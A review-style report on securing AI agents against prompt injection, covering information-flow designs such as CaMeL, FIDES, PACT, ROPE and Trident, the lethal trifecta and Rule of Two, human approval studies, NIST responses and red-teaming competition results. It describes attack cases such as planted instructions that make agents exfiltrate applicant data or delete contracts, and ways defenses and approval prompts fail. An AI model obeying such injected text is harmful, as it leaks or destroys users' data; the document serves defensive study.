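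Policies can also be wrong, and a single policy can block legitimate actions while allowing harmful ones. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, examine a CaMeL policy for payments. Roughly, it requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the details of the payment. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a certain sender, the policy blocks the legitimate payment because the account details come from the bill rather than the user. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop, the agent may look up the price online. An attacker who controls the web page can then inflate the amount, and the policy allows the payment because Joe is the right recipient.

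Information can also leak through the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the supplier learns about the merger from receiving the email, even if the email contains nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues prove that their labels stop forbidden direct flows of data, but they deliberately leave out indirect leaks like this one. Blocking such leaks would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read anything secret.

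Finally, the guarantees depend on what the designers trust. Costa and colleagues trust the tool descriptions, so their design does not protect against a poisoned description from a malicious MCP server, nor does it protect against malicious code inside a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's initial prompt as another gap. An honest user might paste a paragraph from a web page into a request, and the planning model would treat a stranger's text as the user's own.

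### When one protected agent instructs another

Labels also have to stay attached to data as it passes from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator passed work to one agent that could search a database and another that could send emails and Slack messages. The researchers asked the agents to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

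The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence telling the messaging agent what to send. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers had set no policies on individual tools. A policy that recipients must come from the user would probably not have helped, because the messaging agent would have mistaken the attacker's address for one the user had supplied. As with the summaries that defeated Progent, the system gave a stranger's text the user's authority because the text had passed through a trusted component.

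Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. For example, the orchestrator instructs the messaging agent to send Julie a summary and passes the summary separately, with its tags. The messaging agent's planning model receives the instruction but not the summary. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with the fix. Because attacks rarely succeeded when each agent had its own protection, the experiment is stronger evidence that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents than that such groups usually fail.

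A stored note can lose its label in the same way. *Trident* therefore treats anything written during an earlier agent task as untrusted when a new task begins. This would keep the agent from treating a planted memory as its own knowledge, but it would also make its legitimate notes less useful.

### FIDES and the design patterns

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the planning model choose one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, instead of requiring it to write the whole program in advance. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents.

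If the model needs to read a variable, it can request the contents. These then enter the context and lower its integrity label, so the harness blocks any later call that needs a trusted context. This is the same privilege-drop rule, but here the agent can often avoid triggering it.

FIDES also has a way to get information from untrusted data with fewer drawbacks. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and software enforces that format. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which is passed to the calendar tool without entering the planner's context.

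A malicious email can still cause an unwanted event or supply false details, but it can pass only one bit to the planner, which is too little to hold a sentence of instructions. Whether one bit is harmless depends on the action it controls, and Costa and colleagues leave that to the policy. They did not include this feature in the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

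CaMeL therefore fixes more before the agent reads anything, while FIDES can handle more tasks whose next step depends on the data. Both belong to a wider family of designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility in return for protection:

| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What the text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the agent does next, if the text is in the results |
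| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | The answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | The values themselves, such as an extracted address |
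| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt once it has produced a query | Which query the agent runs |

The map-reduce pattern suits an assistant that looks through files for this month's invoices and emails the details to the accounts department. In a simple agent, one malicious file could redirect the whole job. With the pattern, the file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

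The context-minimisation pattern defends against a different attacker, the user. A customer might ask a chatbot for a quote on a car and add text meant to get a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database search, and the harness deletes the request before the model writes its reply, so the added text is no longer in the context when the model states the price.

### Rules for individual arguments

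Several designs from 2026 focus on the arguments of a tool call, because the same web page can be a proper source for one argument and a dangerous source for another. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should not influence who receives it.

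The PACT system gives each tool argument one of six roles. An argument can specify a target (such as a recipient or web address), supply content (such as a message body), contain a command, contain a credential, select an object, or change how the tool behaves. Ordinary software tracks each value through the task and checks whether its origin is acceptable for its role. For example, a value from a web page may be used as content but not as a target.

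Fan and colleagues prove that, on such tasks, a monitor that gives each tool a single label and allows or blocks the whole call must either block some legitimate emails or let some hijacked ones through. They say CaMeL and FIDES have this defect, which seems too harsh. The CaMeL policy that Willison describes checks the recipient specifically, and Costa and colleagues explain how FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. PACT's clearer contribution is a standard set of roles, so designers don't have to invent a policy for every tool.

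PACT's protection depends on correct roles and origins. Software that assigned them automatically for 20 real MCP tools got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right. PACT chooses the stricter label when in doubt, so many mistakes should block legitimate work rather than let an attack through, but the proof doesn't cover cases where the software mistakes a recipient field for content. PACT also doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to call a dangerous tool if all the values are trusted. For example, the agent could be made to cancel a booking that the user had only mentioned.

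Fixed roles leave another gap, because the proper source for an argument can change from one task to the next. If a user gives an account number, the agent should pay that account and no other. If the user says to pay the account in Bob's email, the number has to come from the email. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, address this by choosing the permitted sources separately for each task:

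1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model called the router reads the user's request and other trusted information. It decides where each sensitive argument may come from: the request itself, a source the user has named, or the user's own records.
2. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads, using evidence such as the sender's identity as the mail server verified it. An email that merely calls itself a message from Bob doesn't count as one.
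3. Before an action that changes something or sends data out, the software checks that each value whose origin matters appears in full in a permitted source. If a trusted text mentions notevil.com, that doesn't authorise evil.com.

ROPE checks values, not the order of steps, so the agent can change its plan freely. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches an argument with an origin rule. Rewording an attack may lead the model to attempt a different call, but it can't change ROPE's decision about a given value.

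Both results assume that the platform's records of origin are correct and that someone has listed every sensitive argument. Verifying Bob's identity confirms only that he sent the message. ROPE labels each message as a whole, so it would apparently accept an account number from a fraudulent invoice that Bob had forwarded.

Ma and colleagues report that ROPE still fails in some cases. In one test, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treated as text that anyone could have written, so the bill went unpaid. In another, a user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and text in the article got the agent to send her a phishing link as well. ROPE allowed this because the user had chosen Alice as the recipient and no rule covered the wording of the message. *APEX* (2026), which also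 fixes the permitted actions before the agent reads untrusted content, treats attacks as outside its scope if the user has authorised both the action and the use of the attacker's text.

The router is a possible weak point even though no attacker can reach it. Over 60 tasks, a router running on Claude Opus 4.8 relaxed two of the default rules, while one running on the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash relaxed 67. Some attacks then succeeded. A company can forbid the router from relaxing any default, but the system will then refuse more legitimate requests.

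### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

These designs work best when the agent can anticipate what the task will need, or at least when its rules already allow for it. Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents often can't plan ahead this way. If a programmer asks an agent to run some tests and fix whatever fails, the next step depends on the error message, and each repair can reveal a new error. In another of their examples, an agent tries to fetch sales figures from a billing service, which replies that the address it used no longer exists. The agent needs to look up the new address, but if it sticks to its original plan, it can only try the old one again.

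Writing extra branches into the plan helps with a few foreseeable problems, but nobody can list every error a program might produce, and each branch is another path that an attacker might steer the agent towards. Policies are also hard to write in advance, because a programmer who asks why a service keeps crashing doesn't know which log files the agent will need to read. CaMeL and similar designs may also do better in tests than in practice, because only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark, require a change of plan or policy.

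Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably cannot offer reliable guarantees, and they advise developers to build more specialised agents. They apply three of their six patterns to an email and calendar assistant but only one to a software engineering agent.

Other designers let the plan change but limit how much a stranger can influence the change. *Trident* does this for a task much like the earlier one. The user's manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to handle whatever the caterer requests, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. One model plans without seeing the email, a second reads the email but has no tools, and a third writes the policy from the user's request and other trusted information. A monitor, which is ordinary software, checks all their outputs.

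The planner can ask questions about the email, but it sees only answers from a fixed list. The monitor subtracts the size of each answer, in bits, from a budget. Asking whether the email contains an invoice uses one bit. Asking which of three approved suppliers sent it uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The two questions have six possible pairs of answers, so whatever an attacker writes in the email, these answers can lead the planner to at most six courses of action.

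More generally, let *β* be the budget for such answers and *σ* the budget for other signals an attacker could influence, such as whether a tool call fails. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(*β* + *σ*)

different courses of action by the agent. With a total budget of ten bits, that is 1,024. With a budget of zero, untrusted text has no influence on the plan, as in a CaMeL program without branches. A computer has checked the proof, which doesn't require any of the models to behave well.

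The formula limits how many things an attacker can make the agent do, but not how harmful they are. A single bit can decide whether the agent deletes a file. *Trident* therefore also needs its policy, which in this example allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's supplier records. An attacker who writes a different account number into the email gains nothing, because the monitor accepts only the recorded account. But the amount comes from the email, so a false invoice could still get the agent to overpay an approved supplier, up to the limit.

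Xiang and colleagues would give a model a larger role because, they argue, ordinary rules often can't determine whether a change of plan makes sense. For example, a program can detect that an agent is trying to use a new web address, but not whether the address is relevant to the task. They would let a model decide, but show it only a structured description of the proposed change and never the raw web page. This gives up a complete formal guarantee, but they think the realistic aim for general-purpose agents is to defeat simple attacks and make the rest difficult. The Frontier Model Forum also expects that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers.

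The remaining option is to ask the user, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce the number of requests. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, their agent can ask the user once to vouch for the email, instead of asking them to approve each job. That avoids nine interruptions, but a mistake can do more harm. If the email also contains text that the user can't see, vouching for the email makes the hidden text trusted too.

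*Trident* distinguishes requests by how much of the task they leave the content to specify. "Deal with the caterer's invoice" indicates who should receive money and for what, and a policy can use that information. "Do what Jane's email says" provides almost no such information, and no policy can always identify which instructions in the email the user would have wanted the agent to follow.

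## The view that access and exposure decide the harm

A hijacked model can do damage only through what its agent can access. A June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum compares the effect of the same injection on two agents. The injection might do little harm to an agent with few tools, running in a tight sandbox. An agent with broad access to files and stored credentials could leak data or make unauthorised changes. People who hold this view therefore ask who can write to the system and what the system can access, as security engineers have asked about ordinary software for decades.

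A rough formula shows how this view relates to the others. The expected loss from hijacking is

*n* × *p* × *L*

where *n* is the number of malicious texts that reach the agent, *p* is the chance that each one hijacks it, and *L* is the loss per hijacking. Training lowers *p*, limits on exposure lower *n*, and limits on access lower *L*. If an assistant can send any file anywhere, five hijackings could expose everything the user has. If it can only save drafts, they produce five drafts that nobody has sent. Because the attacker chooses the action, *L* should be the worst thing the agent is able to do. A company can estimate that from a list of permissions.

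### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If any one is missing, the theft fails, even if the attacker's text completely deceives the model.

People can easily give an agent all three capabilities without noticing. An email tool brings in untrusted content. Any tool that makes web requests can carry data out, and so can an image that loads from another site or a link that the user clicks. GitHub's official MCP server had all three by itself. It could read issue reports filed by strangers, access private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found there.

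Vendors promptly fixed almost all the vulnerabilities of this kind that Willison collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But vendors can't do this when users combine tools themselves, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination altogether.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

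- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the agent, such as a file or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously, and Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

If *P*ᵢ is the set of properties that tool *i* gives the agent, the rule for a session with *k* tools is

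|*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₖ| ≤ 2

Tools that each satisfy the rule can therefore break it when combined. Meta suggests that tools could declare their properties, which would let ordinary software check the combination.

Meta modelled its rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Since 2019, as Willison (2025) notes in *Chromium Docs*, Chromium has told programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. This older rule would be stricter for agents. If a language model counts as the unsafe component, an agent that reads strangers' text could not have high privilege, whereas Meta's rule would let it read private data as long as it couldn't act on the outside world.

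An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to them. The switch has to be one-way because a malicious page may still be in the agent's context.

Starting a new session doesn't always remove property A, because an agent that loads a planted memory has the property again even if it reads no new mail. An agent that reads mail and private files could also pass a stranger's instruction to another agent that can send messages. In that case, the rule has to cover both agents as one system.

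### The email assistant with one element removed

The email assistant described earlier reads new mail, searches the user's files and sends clients the documents they request, so it has all three elements.

The harness could remove untrusted content by showing the assistant only mail from approved senders. The user would have to deal with everyone else's mail, including requests from new clients. The mail server would need to verify each sender, and the file search would need a similar filter because outsiders wrote some of the documents.

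The user loses the most if the assistant's access to private data is removed. The assistant could no longer open files or old mail, so it couldn't find the documents that clients want. It might still send brochures and price lists in reply to enquiries at a public address. Meta's broader definition also covers sensitive systems, so the assistant would have to stop using the user's own account, which counts as one because people trust messages that come from it.

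Without a way to send data out, the assistant could still read the mail, find the right contract and draft a reply. The user would have to check the recipient and the attachment and press "send", which is tedious with fifty requests a day. Meta would also accept automatic sending to trusted recipients. The harness also has to block less obvious ways of sending data out, such as web addresses the assistant composes and images that load from elsewhere.

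### Harm without theft

Suppose the assistant can't send anything but can still sort and delete mail. Hidden text in a newsletter causes it to delete a client's signed contract and every reminder about it. No data has leaked, and the assistant never had all three elements of the trifecta. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and praises Meta's rule for also covering changes of state. This assistant has all three properties in Meta's rule, so it would need supervision.

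Deletion is also easier to repair than theft. If the mail server keeps deleted messages for thirty days, the user can restore the contract, but nobody can recall a leaked file.

Willison then objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's text can make it change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter for the user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

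Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on how "sensitive" is defined. A team's shared calendar may contain no secrets, yet wiping it could disrupt a week's work. A designer who classes the calendar as not sensitive could satisfy the rule and still allow the attack.

Meta counts misinformation in an agent's reply among the less serious outcomes, which the rule doesn't address. This ranking is often reasonable, but a summary that leaves out a contract deadline could do more harm than a leaked email.

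### Controls on access

Least privilege is more useful when permissions change with the task. Frontier Model Forum describes controls that let users allow or restrict particular tools for each task, or grant one-time access to sensitive information. It also suggests "adaptive least privilege", in which an agent receives a permission when a task requires it and loses it as soon as the task ends. This is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, because the user would have to keep granting the same permission. Each grant must also be based on the user's request, because if the agent can justify new access by citing an email, the email's author can ask for that access.

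Short-lived credentials limit the harm from theft because a stolen login that expires after ten minutes soon becomes useless, but a hijacked agent can still do a lot of harm in that time. If the agent has its own identity, a mail server can set tighter limits for the agent than for its user, record the agent's actions separately and cut off its access without locking the user out. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

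How well a sandbox confines an agent depends on its design. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let a program escape, while each virtual machine runs its own copy of that core. Neither design stops an agent from misusing the user's email account if the sandbox contains a login to it, because the agent can do that without escaping.

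Willison considers outgoing connections the easiest element of the lethal trifecta to remove. His *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* welcomes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The mode restricts network requests that could carry data to an attacker, using rules that don't depend on a model's judgement, but injected text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode for people at elevated risk and acknowledged that it reduces functionality. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

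Lists of permitted destinations have failed in several products. Salesforce's list included a domain that had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own servers, which were trustworthy, but an attacker with an account there could collect a user's files. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval, and opening the message could leak data through images hosted elsewhere. A designer therefore has to ask who can receive data at each permitted address, as well as who owns the address.

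An agent that browses while logged out can't access the user's accounts. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Stuckey recommended this mode for tasks that don't need those accounts, and logged-in browsing mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison approved of the logged-out mode but thought it unfair to leave such decisions to users. Logging out doesn't remove private information that the agent already holds. In an attack that Willison described in July 2026, a researcher extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memories of earlier conversations. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

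Some developers steer users towards directories of vetted tools to protect them from malicious suppliers, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing any other tool in a sandbox before giving it real data. Vetting might have caught the poisoned addition tool that Invariant Labs built, but a tool from an honest supplier can still deliver text written by a stranger, as GitHub's own server did.

### Human approval

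Meta relies on human approval for agents with all three properties, and many coding agents ask before running risky commands. Approval works only if the person reads the request, can see what it will do and knows enough to judge it. Cursor's approval dialog hid the stolen keys, so users couldn't see what they were approving. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

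Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals.

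Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier that reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Pairing a person with the classifier would have helped little, because the testers missed most of the commands that it missed. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

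The study has limits. Anthropic was promoting the automatic reviewer that performed better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The study also measured approval of dangerous commands in general, not of commands that resulted from an injection. Still, the gap is so large that somewhat more careful users probably wouldn't close it.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also from Anthropic, notes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

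Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have disliked a plan for reasons unrelated to security, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to fewer, larger decisions. A designer could ask users to approve only the few actions that are irreversible or involve a new recipient, and let ordinary software handle the rest. A plan that the user approves before the agent reads any outside text gives less protection if the agent can later depart from it.

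Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. Willison agreed that it was better than constant prompts but pointed out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubted that any reviewer could recognise a malicious software package if installing it looked like a routine part of the job, and concluded that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

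### The responses to NIST

In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and gave them until 9 March to reply. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments. Respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Okta, banks, trade associations and university researchers.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

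NIST probably encouraged the first answer by setting aside flaws that agents share with other software and asking for threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems". Some respondents still stressed the continuity with older threats. Perplexity's filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), connects the problem to buffer overflows and code injection, both old problems in ordinary software.

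Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position on remedies was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. Many also wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, and several wanted the stakes to determine when a human must approve an action. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint.

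These responses show what the organisations believe and recommend, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed or how many attacks each control prevents. The respondents also chose to take part, and some sell what they recommend. Okta, for instance, sells identity management and wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a company whose design becomes the standard could gain a lasting advantage over competitors.

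The Frontier Model Forum's brief isn't fully independent support for this consensus either, because the Forum represents AI developers and was a respondent. In its filing, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Forum asked for more research on resistance to prompt injection and for repeatable ways to measure it, so it doesn't regard access controls as a complete answer. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December.

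### Agents that need all three

The most serious objection to this view is that the most useful agents need private data, outside content and the ability to act. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that agents already deployed in businesses often have all three. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background jobs where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Anthropic's results make this problem more serious, since they suggest that approval works worst when an agent asks often.

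But access can be limited without being removed. The email assistant could keep all three properties if ordinary software let it send each client only documents from that client's own folder, and only to the address already on file. A stranger who hijacked the assistant could then make it send a client some of the client's own papers, which would be a nuisance but would rarely do serious harm. Someone who had taken over a client's email account could obtain that client's files, but nobody else's. The user would still have to handle new clients, changed addresses and misfiled documents. Designs that track the origin of data can set more precise limits, but their policies take more work to write.

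Coding agents are harder to restrict in this way. In Meta's example, an agent that changes internal systems without constant approval reads only material from trusted authors, but much programming depends on packages and documentation that strangers wrote. A coding agent can work on a copy of the code with test credentials, and a person can review the result before it reaches the live system. This single review replaces hundreds of small approvals, although the reviewer could still miss a malicious change.

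A request to handle whatever arrives doesn't define a narrower set of permissions for an assistant. The user has to either give the assistant less to do or accept that a successful attacker could do anything the assistant is allowed to do.

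## Are more capable models harder to hijack?

Limiting what an agent can reach always has some downside for the user. Such limits would be harder to justify if more capable models were very hard to deceive, as OpenAI's forecast about a maximally intelligent model suggests. If robustness grows with capability, hijacking could become less common as developers replace old models with new ones. But attackers use language models too, and if their attacks improve as fast as the models' resistance, the problem will stay about as serious as it is now.

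So far, newer models from developers that train against hijacking have usually been harder to hijack than their predecessors. But capability by itself explains little of the difference in how easily models are hijacked, and a stronger attacker can undo much of that improvement.

### Three things that change together

Whether an attack works depends on how capable the defending model is, how much security training it has had, and how capable the attacker is. These tend to rise together, because developers also train their more capable models harder against injection, and attackers soon get similarly capable models.

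A simple equation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *A* the attacker's capability, *D* the defender's capability and *T* the defender's security training. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* + *aA* − *bD* − *cT*

The left side rises with *p*, *k* is a constant, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive weights on the three factors. If *A* and *D* rise by the same amount and training (*T*) stays fixed, *p* falls only if *b* is larger than *a*. People who expect the problem to fade by itself are assuming this is the case, while those who rely on training need only *T* to rise fast enough to offset the difference.

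The real relationship is surely more complicated, since training may work better on a more capable model. But most published comparisons change *D* and *T* at once, so they can't separate *b* from *c*.

### The public competitions

Gray Swan ran the first very large test in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Attacks through outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made as the agent's user. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of harmful behaviour in the test. Robustness had only a limited correlation with a model's size, capability or use of extra reasoning. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

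In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a competition that covered only indirect injection. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were still finding new ways to hijack even the strongest models when the competition ended.

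Dziemian and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation between that score and the attack success rate was *r* = −0.31, where −1 would mean that attack success fell in a perfectly straight line as scores rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The *p*-value was 0.3, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if capability and attack success were unrelated.

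This is weak evidence for a link, but it doesn't rule one out. With 13 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with either a strong protective effect or a slightly harmful one. A score on science questions may also be a poor measure of whatever helps a model detect manipulation.

The company that made a model was a better guide to its robustness than its capability was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Claude and GPT models had noticeably lower rates than most others. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were more robust, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family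 and its training matter more than raw capability.

Security training didn't guarantee robustness either. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were generally less robust. They included SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection.

The organisers made attacks easier by showing attackers the conversation and the exact action to trigger, and by asking companies to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs. But they also made attacks harder by allowing only one turn, so attackers couldn't build up to a request over a long exchange. Most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have affected the results. When the researchers later reran a collection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. Because of these conditions, the comparison between models is more informative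 than the success rates themselves.

### Attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones

That collection contained 2,679 attacks, each of which had worked on at least one model in the competition. The researchers tried them on all 13 models and on two that had not been in the competition. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, though they worked much more often on other weak models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses that attacks tend to transfer from more robust models to less robust ones, but not the other way around.

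Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack strong enough to overcome good security training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, which supports their view. But selection could explain much of the pattern, because an attack that passes a hard test will usually pass an easier one. Participants could also reuse an attack that had worked on one model against another, which would inflate the transfer rates.

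An attacker can develop an attack on the most robust model available, without access to the target agent, and then send it to agents running on cheaper models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker succeeded in a similar way.

The pattern also affects how to read any test built from old attacks. Fewer than 2% of the attacks in the collection had succeeded against Opus 4.5, so most were attacks that strong models were likely to resist. In the test, 2.5% of the whole collection worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also had an advantage because nobody in the competition had written attacks for it.

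### Newer models, conflicting rankings

Developers have since replaced all the models in that competition, and Gray Swan has held further rounds. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August.

Anthropic published results in September for 1,804 attacks from the earlier of these rounds. It left out models that the participants had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases for the new Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so this result again suggests that a developer's training matters more than the size of its model.

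A second test in the same document gives almost the opposite ranking of Claude models. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test's 40 coding scenarios, and it made 200 attempts in each. With extra safeguards off and reasoning on, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 2.68% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against the less capable Sonnet 5. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in 7 against Sonnet 5. With the recorded attacks, by contrast, 15 attempts in coding produced a success against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time.

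The reversal may be partly due to how the test worked. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it may work better against some of their successors than others. A filter for dangerous topics also sends some Fable 5.1 requests to the older Opus 4.8, which happened in about half of the coding runs with recorded attacks. Anthropic found that this made no difference there, but it could matter against a stronger attacker. In an earlier coding test of the same size, Opus 5's rate was 0.56%, about a fifth of the new figure, so changing the test can affect a model's rate as much as changing the model does.

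Other recent results also disagree about capability:

- *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%.
- TechRepublic reports that on OpenAI's own indirect attacks, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly more often than its companion models, at 3.77% compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In the next generation, the flagship was far more robust than the cheaper model.
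- *I-HITL* (2026) tested ten models with attacks meant to remove a spending cap, steal credentials or take over an account. The more advanced GPT and Gemini models were generally more resilient than the less advanced ones, and no attack on a Claude model succeeded.

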